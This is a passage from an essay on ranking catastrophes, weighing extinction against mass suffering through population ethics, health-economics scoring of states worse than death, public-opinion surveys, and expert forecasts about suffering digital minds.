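### Reasons to leave the order open

Whether extinction or mass suffering is worse depends on contested values, which is the obvious reason not to put both on one scale. But the disagreement is narrower than it looks. Mass suffering is worse under negative utilitarianism, lexical thresholds, the procreation asymmetry, and views that weigh happiness and suffering equally or give suffering more weight. Ranking extinction as worse requires a further belief, such as that any life is better than none.

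People disagree much more about futures that mix happiness and suffering. Whether Daniel's universe, three quarters happy and one quarter full of suffering, is better than extinction depends on how much weight one gives to suffering, so anyone who gave it a fixed place on a severity scale would be taking a side.

Another reason is that deaths, lost futures and suffering are different kinds of harm. A death deprives someone who exists, a lost future mostly does not, and suffering is bad for whoever feels it. Still, people can compare different kinds of harm in clear cases. For example, one painless death is less bad than the torture of a million people.

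Close cases are harder. Suppose someone can't say whether extinction or a thousand years of bleak but bearable tyranny is worse. If the two were equally bad, any improvement to the tyranny, such as one more day of rest each year, would make extinction the worse of the two. So if the person still can't rank them after the improvement, the two weren't equally bad to begin with. Many philosophers call such a pair incomparable. Others think that one outcome is worse but the person doesn't know which, or that "worse" is too vague for the question to have an answer.

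If some outcomes are incomparable, single numbers can't record how bad they are, because any two numbers can be compared. Grouping these outcomes in one top level doesn't avoid the problem, because anyone who uses that level in a calculation treats them all as equally bad, which is also a ranking.

Incomparability also causes problems for decision-makers. A government might have a plan that carries a 1% risk of the milder tyranny. Since it regards neither that tyranny nor extinction as worse, it could switch to a plan with a 1% risk of extinction, and later to one with a 1% risk of the original tyranny. Each switch seems permissible, but the government ends up with a worse plan than it started with.

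### What the alternatives cost

A purely descriptive scale would record what happens in an outcome without grading how bad it is. It could have one category for the death of every human and another for a trillion beings in severe pain for a century, with neither ranked above the other.

Greaves considers whether "existential catastrophe" should have a descriptive definition. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had suggested to her that this might have advantages, one being that it would suit scientific settings that discourage the language of good and bad. Greaves thinks researchers could keep a definition that refers to value and study the most likely cases, such as a lasting takeover involving AI, in separate and more neutral work. She also points out that a descriptive definition would only shift the moral disagreement. People would agree on which events count as existential catastrophes but disagree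 about how bad they are, whereas with a definition based on value, they agree that existential catastrophes are terrible but disagree about which events qualify. Greaves finds neither clearly better for discussion. For a severity scale, though, a descriptive definition has a practical advantage, because forecasters with different values could estimate the probability of the same outcome.

Descriptions can also leave out outcomes that matter. In one of Greaves's examples, a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, who all live in unrelieved torture. They outnumber everyone expected to live after 2200, but they have no descendants, and life returns to normal after the sadist dies. This could destroy as much expected value as extinction, yet a definition that required permanent damage would exclude it. Greaves thinks excluding it might be reasonable, because the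 case is unrealistic and a narrower definition helps people focus on real dangers. On a severity scale, however, the same exclusion would misrank one of the worst imaginable outcomes.

The word "permanent" can also make a category too narrow. Greaves describes a world dictatorship that will probably last until humanity dies out but has about a 1% chance of being overthrown. A category for permanent dictatorships, read strictly, would omit it. Designers could set a cut-off, such as a 95% chance of lasting, but they would have to decide how large a chance of overthrow matters, which is partly a value judgment.

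The main drawback for users is that the categories don't help them choose between a policy that makes extinction less likely and one that makes mass suffering less likely.

A profile gives each outcome a separate score for each kind of harm. Painless extinction would score very badly for deaths and the lost future but not for suffering. A hellish future in which people survived would score very badly for suffering and the lost future but perhaps not for deaths. If one policy does better on every score, users can choose it without deciding how much each kind of harm matters.

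Such clear results become rare as designers add scores. If each score is equally likely to favour either of two policies, and the scores are independent, the chance that all *n* of them favour the same policy is 2^(1−*n*). That is one in four for three scores and one in 512 for ten, the number of harm categories in the MIT survey. Real scores tend to rise and fall together, so agreement would be more common. But when the scores conflict, the user has to weight the different harms, which produces a single scale again.

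Designers could instead publish a separate ranking for each of several value systems, and each ranking could have its own benchmark. Greaves suggests in a footnote that people who doubt extinction is bad, given what humans do to animals, could still measure catastrophes against the intrinsic value of human lives that extinction would destroy.

With separate rankings, users can see which choices depend on ethics. A policy that turns some futures of mass suffering into flourishing ones, without changing the chance of extinction, is an improvement on all five views named above. Disaster shelters that save humanity without improving its future are not, because negative utilitarians would prefer an empty future. When the rankings conflict, users have to pick one or combine them into one estimate. The publisher also has to decide which value systems to include, and people whose views are left out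 have no reason to trust the result.

### Scoring states worse than death

Health economists have scored outcomes worse than death for decades, though some people doubt that this can be done. They measure the benefit of medical treatments in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which combine length and quality of life. A year in full health counts as 1, being dead counts as 0, and a year in poor health usually falls in between. According to *Drop Dead* (Sampson, Parkin and Devlin, 2020), the researchers who developed the method suggested as early as 1972 that some states might be worse than being dead and should have negative values.

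Many of these values come from the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The newer version has five levels for each, from no problems to extreme ones, which makes 5⁵ = 3,125 possible health states. A patient's five answers form a purely descriptive profile, which a separate "value set" converts into one number using the preferences of a particular population. In *How Far Have We Come With EQ-5D-5L Value Sets?*, Thakumar, Kennedy-Martin and colleagues counted 55 value sets for this version by May 2025. The EQ-5D therefore combines one shared way of describing health states with many ways of ranking them, and a severity scale for AI outcomes could do the same.

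Researchers find the numbers by interviewing members of the public, usually with a method called the time trade-off. It works as follows:

1. The interviewer describes a health state and asks the person to imagine living in it for ten years and then dying.
2. The person decides whether this would be better or worse than dying immediately.
3. If it would be better, the interviewer offers a shorter life in full health and varies its length until the person finds the two lives equally good. Someone who thinks six healthy years are as good as ten years of chronic back pain gives back pain a value of 6/10 = 0.6.
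4. If it would be worse, the interviewer adds ten healthy years before the ten years in the state. The person then compares this twenty-year life with a shorter, entirely healthy one, and the interviewer again varies the shorter life until the two seem equally good.

The healthy years in step 4 are called lead time. They are necessary because a person who would rather die at once has no years left to give up. Suppose someone finds ten healthy years followed by ten years in the state equal to four healthy years. The value of the state is then

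(4 − 10) / 10 = −0.6

The formula assumes that the value of a life is the sum of the values of its years. If a year in the state is worth *v*, the longer life is worth 10 + 10*v* and the shorter one 4, so *v* = −0.6. The person has given up six healthy years to avoid ten bad ones. The calculation also assumes that the tenth year in a terrible state is as bad as the first, which is doubtful for both pain and despair.

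Researchers first tried using lead time for every state. According to *Introducing the composite time trade-off*, people found this difficult, and their answers depended strongly on how the interviewer framed the choice. The composite method therefore uses lead time only for states that people consider worse than being dead.

### The floor at −1

A person who would give up all ten healthy years to avoid the state gives it a value of (0 − 10)/10 = −1. Someone who would have given up fifty gets the same score. With *L* healthy years followed by *D* years in the state, the lowest possible value is −*L*/*D*. If the state lasted one year instead of ten, the floor would be −10. The floor comes from the interview's design, so it doesn't show that no state is worse than −1.

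An older British study used a different procedure and got much lower numbers. People compared immediate death with a ten-year life divided between full health and the bad state. The most extreme answer available was that three months in the state would cancel out nine years and nine months of full health. If 117 healthy months plus three bad ones have a total value of zero, then 117 + 3*v* = 0, and *v* = −39. The researchers rescaled the negative values so that the lowest was −1. Sampson and colleagues infer that the researchers wanted the scale to be as long below zero as above it. The rescaling reduced the largest possible exchange ratio, *k*, from 39 to 1.

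A floor distorts averages because it limits extreme answers at only one end of the scale. Suppose three people's true values for a state are 0.5, −0.5 and −4. The average is about −1.33, but if the interview has a floor of −1 and records the last answer as −1, the average becomes about −0.33. The state then appears only mildly bad, even though one person considers it four times as bad as full health is good.

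Statisticians try to correct for this. *A systematic review of the methodologies and modelling approaches* (Rowen, Mukuria and McDool, 2022) found that researchers most often analysed time trade-off answers with a Tobit model that treats −1 as "−1 or lower". The model uses the pattern of answers above −1 to estimate how far below it the hidden values lie. This is better than taking −1 literally, but the estimate depends on assumptions about answers nobody gave.

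The worst EQ-5D state, with extreme problems of every kind, has a negative value in the three British value sets and in the Danish, Hungarian and American ones. Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026) compare the British sets in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, and *A head-to-head comparison of the EQ-5D-5L and 15D descriptive systems* gives the Danish and Hungarian values. The American values can be calculated from the scale lengths in *EQ-5D-5L measurement properties are superior to EQ-5D-3L across the continuum of health*.

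| Value set | Levels per question | Value of the worst state |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 1990s | Three | −0.594 |
| England, 2018 | Five | −0.285 |
| UK, 2026 | Five | −0.567 |
| United States | Three | −0.109 |
| United States | Five | −0.573 |
| Denmark | Five | −0.758 |
| Hungary | Five | −0.848 |

*A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria, Nathan and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest UK set, based on 1,200 interviews in which people valued 102 health states. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which judges whether treatments offer England's health service good value for money, adopted the set on 27 August 2026. NICE never recommended the 2018 set for England, because independent reviewers doubted its data and statistical model.

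These numbers vary for reasons besides people's preferences. The English and British studies in the table used different samples, interview tasks and models. The method also affects how many states fall below zero. *Valuing health-related quality of life* reports that more than a third did in the UK set from the 1990s, compared with 5.1% in the 2018 set for England. Every value set in the table puts the worst state below death. This supports the ranking more strongly than the size of the gap, so −0.567 is not a reliable measurement of how much worse than death extreme illness is.

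### Disagreement behind the averages

A national average can hide disagreement about whether some states are worse than being dead. In *A threshold explanation for the lack of variation*, Roudijk, Donders and Stalmeier (2022) examined answers from 983 people in the Netherlands, who each valued ten states, including the worst. Of these, 382 rated none of their ten as worse than being dead. Two others gave all ten the lowest possible value, even though one was always very mild, so they may have misunderstood the task.

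Researchers also disagree about whether the negative numbers mean much. Earlier studies pooled the negative answers and found that they hardly fell as the states became more severe. Roudijk and colleagues attribute this to a change in who gives negative answers. Suppose one person values a bad state at −0.3 and a worse one at −0.5, while a second person gives only the worse state a negative value, −0.1. The average negative answer is −0.3 for both states, even though the first person's values fell.

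When Roudijk and colleagues analysed each person separately, values fell as severity rose, and more steeply for negative answers than for positive ones. This is good evidence against the simple version of the criticism, but it doesn't fully answer it, because their model starts each person's lines for positive and negative answers at the same point near full health. A line from there to a set of negative answers would slope steeply downwards even if those answers were all identical.

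Beliefs that have little to do with health also affect where people place death on a health scale. An Irish study, *Euthanasia, religiosity and the valuation of health states*, found that such beliefs can strongly affect how people set the ends of the scale. People's views on human extinction could similarly reflect their religion or attachment to humanity as much as any comparison of suffering with happiness.

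### Whether a scale could leave death out

Sampson and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop asking people to compare health states with being dead. They argue that death isn't a state of health, and that describing it on the EQ-5D gives odd results. A dead person can't walk, wash or work but feels no pain or anxiety, and many value sets score that combination above zero, the value assigned to being dead. Researchers could anchor the scale to something else, such as the worst state imaginable or unconsciousness. For most decisions, only the size of an improvement matters, and that doesn't depend on where zero is. Dead people would still have no QALYs, because they have no years to count.

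This works only for treatments that change the quality of life but not its length. Suppose a patient can have ten years in a state worth 0.2 (2 QALYs) or three years in full health (3 QALYs). If we move zero to the worst state, previously worth −0.6, and keep full health at 1, the value of 0.2 becomes (0.2 + 0.6)/1.6 = 0.5. The order of the two options then reverses, because the first gives 5 QALYs and the second still gives 3.

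Moving the zero point doesn't change how outcomes compare on a scale of whole outcomes, but it can on a scale for single years or lives, because totals shift more when there are more years or lives. An empty future has no lives in it, so its total stays at zero while the totals for populated futures change. A scale of how good lives are can therefore compare two equally large populations without a position for nonexistence, but it can't compare either of them with extinction. Some wellbeing scales leave death out, and *Happy with Your Capabilities?*, which develops values for one of them, acknowledges that this makes it unclear how being dead would relate to the scale.

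Even people who agreed on the values of hell, extinction and utopia could choose different policies if they placed the middling futures differently. The new UK value set for health states shows a similar effect. The worst state has nearly the same value as in the old set, but switching sets changed how treatments compare. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) recalculated 39 past decisions. The cost of gaining one QALY rose by a median of 59% for non-cancer drugs that don't extend life, and fell by a median of 12% for cancer drugs. The new set gives higher values to mild and moderate illness, so extending a patient's life gains more QALYs and relieving such illness gains fewer.

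### Where the comparison with health breaks down

Health economics shows that people can give meaningful scores to outcomes both better and worse than death, and that they can rank the same described outcomes in different ways. Those scores don't transfer to AI catastrophes.

In a time trade-off interview, people judge their own lives. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the Office of Health Economics, a research organisation in London, explains that questions about what society should do can get different answers. When researchers ask how the health service should treat people near the end of life, many respondents favour improving the quality of life over extending it, but the new value set, built from personal choices, tends to favour extending it.

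Personal choices also allow people to disagree without anyone losing out. *Enhancing Patient Participation in Co-Productive Decision-Making With Personal Value Sets* describes a tool in which patients place the worst health state above or below death. If a patient very strongly prefers death, that state gets a value of −0.43, while the opposite answer gives it about 0.23. Doctors can use each patient's number because the treatment mainly affects that patient. Extinction and mass suffering would happen to everyone, so people with opposite rankings couldn't each have the outcome they prefer.

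One person's death also differs from extinction because friends, institutions and later generations remain. The zero in a QALY calculation means only that the person has no more years, and it leaves out everything Parfit thought made the last 1% of deaths so important. A state scored at −0.6 is worse than death for one person, but it doesn't follow that the same suffering across humanity would be worse than extinction.

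Interviewers could change the question to include that loss. They could ask people to compare ten thousand good years for humanity, followed by ten thousand years of misery, with a shorter good period that ends in painless extinction. If people judged the two equally valuable when the shorter period lasted four thousand years, the misery would score −0.6 by the same arithmetic. Scores still could not fall below −1, and respondents would have to imagine periods longer than recorded history.

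Nobody can rate an empty world or a civilisation in permanent agony from experience. Most people who value severe illness in interviews are also imagining it, but others have lived with it, and researchers can ask them. For one Swedish value set, nearly 26,000 people rated their own health.

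## What people's judgments show about suffering, happiness and extinction

Health economists ask people about illnesses they might have themselves. Psychologists have asked the public how much happiness would make up for a given amount of suffering in a whole population, and how bad it would be if humanity ended. The answers show how far people's judgments support an asymmetric view, and whether people share Parfit's belief that the last deaths matter most.

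### How much happiness makes up for suffering

Much of the evidence comes from *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022), which reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. The first experiment divided 474 Americans into two groups. One group imagined a world of 1,000 people, some of whom constantly had experiences like falling in love, while the rest constantly had experiences like being tortured. They said what percentage would have to be happy for the world to be "overall positive rather than negative", meaning that its existence would be better than its nonexistence.

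The average answer was 76%, or about three happy people for each unhappy one. The other group judged a world in which everyone alternated between happiness and unhappiness, and on average wanted people to be happy 75% of the time.

This doesn't show that people give suffering extra moral weight, because they may think that torture is more intense than love. A later experiment with 278 Americans was designed to rule this out. It used mild feelings, and participants were told that an hour of the good ones followed by an hour of the bad ones would leave a typical person neutral. On average, participants still wanted 62% of people to be happy, or about 1.6 happy people for each unhappy one. But the most common answer was 51%, and the 37% of participants who answered 50% or 51% therefore weighed happiness and suffering equally, while others raised the average with higher answers.

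Both the new instructions and the change from extreme to mild feelings could have contributed to the fall from 76% to 62%. In another experiment, which used mild feelings without saying that they were equally intense, the average was 65%. The instructions therefore seem to have lowered the average by only about three points.

That other experiment also tested whether people's answers followed the intensity of the feelings. Its 356 participants saw a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the greatest bliss imaginable), with mild feelings at −1 and +1. The last column shows the answer someone would give by adding up the scores with equal weights.

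| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average share of happy people required | Share required by equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72% | 50% |
| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82% | 99% |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 62% | 1% |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 65% | 50% |

The answers moved in the right direction, but not nearly far enough. Taken literally, the third row implies that a unit of suffering matters about 160 times as much as a unit of happiness, and the second row implies about a twentieth as much. Participants seem mostly to have compared the number of happy people with the number of unhappy ones. So these studies support giving suffering somewhat more weight than happiness, but we can't use them to set a value for the exchange ratio, *k*.

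People can give much more extreme answers when the question is different. Caviola and colleagues describe a pilot study by Rozin and Royzman, in which 14 people imagined a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. Everyone refused to press it. Asked how much pleasure would change their minds, nobody named less than 800 minutes. When the pleasure went to many people for a minute each, all but one said that no number of people would be enough. The study was tiny, and it asked people whether they would hurt someone. A person can refuse to do that and still think the world would be better with both the pain and the pleasure than with neither.

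### Larger populations and new people

MacAskill and Assadi think common sense limits how good a world can be but not how bad it can be. In a relevant experiment by Caviola and colleagues, 789 participants chose between pairs of civilisations that would last for millions of years, one ten times as large as the other. They answered on a scale from 1 (strong preference for the smaller civilisation) to 7 (strong preference for the larger), with 4 meaning no preference.

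| Everyone's life is | 1,000 or 10,000 people | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| Neutral | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |

This fits the idea less well than it first appears to. People wanted more happy people only up to a point, and they became more opposed to extra unhappy people as the numbers grew. But the scores for neutral lives, which contain no net happiness or suffering, fell almost as much as the scores for happy ones, so much of the decline must come from a dislike of huge populations. Several participants mentioned overcrowding, even though the instructions had ruled it out. After allowing for this dislike, Caviola and colleagues still found that people cared more about keeping unhappy populations small than about making happy ones large.

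Participants also named an ideal size for each civilisation. The median for the unhappy one was 100 people. Anyone who thought an empty world was better than a miserable one should have said zero, and Caviola and colleagues don't know why more people didn't. The question may have misled participants, since asking for a civilisation's ideal size suggests that the civilisation has to exist.

The asymmetry disappeared when people judged the effect of adding a single person. In one experiment, 157 people imagined a world of a million neutral lives and rated the effect of adding someone with a happiness level of +100 or −100. The happy person scored 5.06 and the unhappy person 3.08 on a seven-point scale, almost equally far from the midpoint of 4. A second experiment with 369 people had a similar result, whether the world was initially empty or held ten billion people.

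Most participants therefore don't seem to hold the procreation asymmetry, the view that creating a happy person is neutral. The economist Spears found a similar result in 2019 by asking people about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% of respondents thought the child's future happiness and suffering were both morally relevant, while 15% thought only the suffering was.

It is harder to tell whether people weigh the two equally in these cases. A seven-point scale is coarse, so someone who thought the unhappy life was three times as bad as the happy one was good could still have chosen "much worse" and "much better". Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, says some of the results appear contradictory. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may judge a change to a population differently from the population as a whole.

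### Whether extinction stands apart

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's thought experiment. They asked 1,251 British participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first two or the last two. Schubert and colleagues counted those who chose the last two as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

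Each participant saw one of five versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. A third reminded participants that survivors could recover and have a long future, which extinction would prevent. A fourth described that future as better than today "in every conceivable way", without war, crime or sadness. Schubert and colleagues repeated the study with 855 Americans.

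| Version | British participants who found extinction uniquely bad | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| Survival leads to utopia | 77% | 67% |

Parfit was right about most people's first reaction. They think mainly of the victims, and 80% of humanity is already most of the victims. But briefly reminding people of the future doubled the proportion who agreed with Parfit, and telling them it would be wonderful raised that proportion to a large majority. Among 71 people recruited for their commitment to reducing existential risk, 86% of those who saw the version with neither addition and ranked the outcomes as expected agreed with him.

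These results concern how much worse people think extinction is than near-extinction. They don't cast doubt on the ranking of extinction as the worst of the three outcomes, which 83% of the British participants who saw the plain version chose. They also don't show whether people would rank anything as worse than extinction, because no version described a miserable future. Such a version would probably have the opposite effect to the utopian one. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, those who expected a better future also tended to think extinction was worse, with a correlation of 0.51.

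*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports newer surveys of 185 Americans in 2022, 143 people in China in 2023 and another 251 Americans in 2024. The researchers asked whether extinction within about a century would be good, bad or neither. In each survey, 66–70% said bad, 7–9% said good and 21–27% said neither.

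In the same research, participants considered a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average they thought extinction was bad even without suffering. One of the reasons they endorsed most strongly was the loss of all human progress, which would make an empty future bad in itself. These findings don't show whether participants would consider extinction better or worse than lasting mass suffering.

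### Heaven, hell and oblivion

Slate Star Codex's *Survey Results* (2016) reports a survey that came closer to asking people to choose between a bad existence and none. The 1,090 respondents were mostly the blog's followers on social media. One question was how certain they would need to be of going to Heaven before they preferred a world with both Heaven and Hell to a world where death is the end.

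The answer implies a personal exchange ratio. If oblivion is worth 0, Heaven 1 and Hell −*k*, someone who needs a probability *p* of Heaven is indifferent when

p × 1 = (1 − p) × k, so k = p / (1 − p)

A person who needs a 50% chance has a *k* of 1, and one who needs 99% has a *k* of 99. In the survey, 320 people demanded certainty, which no finite *k* can represent, and 69 would accept certain damnation. Only those 69 clearly preferred any existence to none, which is the kind of belief that would justify ranking extinction as worse than every other future.

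The range of answers is more informative than the proportions, because the respondents were readers of one blog, they were told to consider only their own happiness, and some commented that their answers depended on which version of Hell they had in mind. Personal preferences also predicted moral views poorly. People who would rather die at once than spend their lives working 16-hour days as cashiers were no more or less likely than others to think it good to create new people.

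A much larger survey, Tegmark's *Superintelligence survey* (2017) for the Future of Life Institute, had 14,866 respondents when the institute published its results. It accompanied Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, and anybody could take it online. One question was "What should a future civilization strive for?" The answers show people's aims, but not how they rank disasters. Someone who wanted a civilisation to put reducing suffering first might still prefer a very unhappy civilisation to none.

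### How far apart experiences can be

In all these surveys, the answers depend on how bad people imagine extreme suffering to be. If the worst pain is only a few times as bad as a headache, many sufferers are needed to outweigh a happy population, but a few may be enough if it is thousands of times as bad. Suppose 999 people have lives worth +1 and one person's life is worth −1,000. The total is −1, although 99.9% of the population is content.

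In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) propose that the most intense pleasures and pains are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest, and common enough to matter for policy. "Valence" is how good or bad an experience feels, and a distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than they would be on a bell curve.

To test it, they surveyed people online in 2019 and kept 97 responses after removing likely bots. Respondents described their most painful and most pleasurable experiences, then said how many times more intense each was than the second most intense of its kind. After ambiguous or inconsistent answers were removed, 77 remained for each question. The median was 2 for both, and the highest answers were 50 for pain and 99 for pleasure. If the top two experiences in a life differ by a factor of two, six more steps of that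 size would bring the difference to more than a factor of a hundred (2⁷ = 128).

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also simulated people who each remembered 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences. The simulated ratios matched the survey better when the experiences came from a heavy-tailed lognormal distribution than when they came from a normal one.

The respondents had also rated each experience from 0 to 10. The median score was 9.6 for the worst pain and 8.0 for the second worst, which suggests a ratio of only 1.2. In 86% of cases, the ratio people stated for pain was larger than the ratio of their scores. Either the scale squeezes very different experiences together near the top, as a pooled top level does, or people exaggerate when they say "twice as bad". The survey can't show which explanation is right, and it relies on the memories of fewer than a hundred people.

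The logarithmic growth of perceived brightness, loudness and weight suggests a narrower range. The Weber–Fechner law gives the strength of a sensation, *S*, as

S = c × log(I / I₀)

Here *I* is the physical intensity of the stimulus, *I₀* is the weakest intensity a person can detect, and *c* is a constant. Making a light ten times as strong therefore adds the same amount of perceived brightness whether the light started out dim or bright. *Beyond Existential Risk* cites some evidence that pleasant feelings follow the same pattern.

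The two findings can both be true, because the law may hold within one kind of experience while the gaps between kinds are vast. MacAskill and Assadi give the example of a parent who finds holding newborn twins less than twice as good as holding one baby, but holding one baby many orders of magnitude better than eating ice cream. The law also describes how a feeling relates to its cause, so it doesn't limit how strong the feeling can be.

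People's choices offer some evidence against very heavy tails, at least for pleasure. In MacAskill and Assadi's straw polls, people generally wouldn't accept a 50% risk of death for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. Fear of death could explain that, so they propose another choice. One option is ten years that always feel as good as the best moments of your life so far. The other is a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, and otherwise ten years that feel neutral. Unless they are avoiding risk for its own sake, people who prefer the first option are treating the best possible experience as less than a thousand times as good as the best they have known, though they may be failing to imagine how good it would be.

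### Whether pain has to be stronger than joy

It is much easier to cause a person terrible pain than rapturous joy. MacAskill and Assadi explain this by evolution. An animal can lose all its future offspring by dying within minutes, but nothing can improve its prospects by as much in that time. Natural selection would therefore have favored stronger responses to danger than to good fortune.

If this is right, the imbalance reflects the conditions in which our ancestors lived, and minds that developed differently needn't share it. A designer could give a digital mind joys as intense as its pains. Shulman's argument that pleasure and pain are equally energy-efficient also becomes easier to believe, because the main evidence against it, the imbalance in humans, would have another explanation.

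The explanation is plausible, but it only removes an objection to symmetry and doesn't establish that symmetry holds. Evolutionary history doesn't answer Knutsson's point that pain might take fewer resources or be easier to build, because that point is about hardware. A capacity for great joy also doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it.

People who give priority to suffering can accept the whole evolutionary explanation and still reject the conclusion that happiness and suffering matter equally. *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, defines its subject as views that give primary or particular importance to preventing suffering. That definition doesn't depend on how intense the suffering or happiness is. Vinding devotes a chapter to the claim that it is wrong to create happiness when doing so brings suffering. If that is wrong, more intense happiness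 wouldn't necessarily make it right. In Vinding's example of the two drugs, the anaesthetic could seem more urgent even if the joy were as strong as the pain.

In the experiment with equally intense feelings, many people seemed to treat the balance of happiness and suffering within one person differently from the balance between people. They accepted that an hour of each would cancel out for the person who felt them, but still wanted more happy people than unhappy ones. That part of the asymmetry could remain even if all minds could feel happiness and suffering equally intensely.

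Evolution might also explain this judgment, since creatures that fear pain so much would naturally overrate its moral importance. Our strong evolved wish to survive and have children could similarly make us overrate the value of humanity's future. Evolutionary explanations therefore give us a reason to distrust both judgments, but don't show which is further from the truth.

### What surveys can settle

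Small changes in a survey can change the answers a lot. Coleman and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be for preventing it to become society's highest priority. The median answer was 20%, but it was 9.5% among people who had first considered the same question about a city of a million. Caviola and colleagues found that people would add suffering people to a miserable world if doing so raised its average happiness. Participants paid more attention to total happiness when prompted to think carefully.

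More careful answers probably deserve more trust, but they still show only what people believe. A majority can be wrong about morality, as those that accepted slavery were. If 90% of people said that mass suffering was worse than extinction, that would give the other 10% a reason to re-examine their view but wouldn't prove it false.

Surveys are better at testing factual claims in moral arguments. A philosopher who defends the procreation asymmetry as common sense needs to explain why so few participants seem to hold it. Someone who says the public already regards extinction as uniquely bad has to explain the 23% figure. Designers who want a severity scale to reflect public values could use surveys to choose its weights, provided they asked the question in several ways and published the range of answers. They would still have to decide how to represent animals, digital minds and future people,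 who can't take part.

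## How AI could cause mass suffering, and how likely that is

A severity level above extinction has little practical use unless an outcome that bad is plausible. Researchers have described several ways AI could lead to one. The Center on Long-Term Risk's beginner's guide calls a suffering risk "incidental" if the suffering is a side effect of pursuing something else, and "agential" if someone causes it on purpose. It also describes natural suffering risks, such as the suffering of wild animals on other planets. AI wouldn't cause those, but a civilisation that used AI to settle space could add to them by spreading wildlife.

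### Digital minds that people neglect or exploit

AI could cause mass suffering without escaping human control. Companies might build computer systems that can feel, and copy them in huge numbers because they do useful work. Some of these systems might suffer, and their owners might not notice or might be unwilling to pay to prevent it. Once an economy depended on such systems, the practice could last for a very long time and spread beyond Earth. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the example of trillions of artificial minds doing computational work under terrible conditions.

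AI systems could suffer on a mass scale only if computers can have experiences, people build a great many that do, and those minds have bad lives that nobody improves. In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad asked 67 experts about each of these conditions for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). They included AI researchers, philosophers, professional forecasters and people who study digital minds. The survey counted only digital minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare.

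Experts' median estimate was a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle. Their median estimate of the chance that one would exist was 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Assuming the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, their median forecast was that digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years, and a trillion within ten.

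About 117 billion people have ever been born. If they lived for 30 years on average, they have lived about 3.5 trillion years in total. A population equivalent to a trillion humans would match that total in three and a half years. Animals have been suffering for far longer than humans have existed, so this wouldn't by itself exceed all the suffering in Earth's history, but a population of that size could eventually exceed it if it kept growing.

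Experts disagreed about whether these lives would be good. Caviola and Saad asked them to rate the net welfare of all digital minds ten years after the first one, from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (roughly neutral) to 7 (strongly positive). The 52 people who answered gave a median of 5 and a mean of 4.4, and 20% of them expected net welfare to be negative. On average they were mildly optimistic, but the question covered only the first decade and only the overall balance. Caviola and Saad point out that a good overall outcome is compatible with catastrophes for some digital minds, just as human history contains many catastrophes even if it has been good on the whole.

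The sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important. Caviola and Saad recruited through digital-minds research groups, academic networks and AI safety organisations, and most participants had some connection to effective altruism, LessWrong or AI safety. This bias may not have affected the dates much. In a separate 2025 survey of 582 AI researchers, the median chance of AI with subjective experience was 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100, although the AI didn't need to have a human-like capacity for welfare. The effect on the welfare ratings is harder to judge, because the people most interested in digital minds include some who hope to create happy ones and others who fear creating miserable ones.

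The optimists' reasons were mostly about design. Developers could build systems that enjoy their work, happy systems might be more productive and easier to sell, and a digital mind might be able to edit its own unpleasant states. Battery hens suffer because better conditions cost money, but making digital workers miserable may not save any money. The pessimists expected developers to optimise for usefulness and obedience instead of happiness. They also mentioned dull work, a lack of legal protection, and training that might hurt if it relied on something like punishment.

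Much therefore depends on whether developers know they have created a mind, since they can't deliberately give a happy life to one they don't believe exists. When experts were asked what share of digital minds people would create intentionally, one large group said almost none and another said almost all, with a median of 37%. Experts also expected the public to greatly underestimate how much digital minds can feel. In a survey that Caviola and Saad cite, 44% of people thought AI could never have real feelings, and 25% thought it could. Even when people were told to imagine that all the relevant experts agreed certain humanlike systems were conscious, most doubted that those systems had much conscious experience.

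In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) sets aside whether AI systems are conscious and counts those with observable traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and general intelligence. Shiller forecasts that there could be hundreds of millions of these systems by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though the plausible range covers several orders of magnitude. In the median case, most are virtual friends, personal assistants and game characters. In the less likely cases with far higher numbers, most replace office workers or take part in simulations. All of these systems are only candidates for moral concern, so the forecasts show that the numbers needed for this route are plausible, but not that any of the systems will suffer.

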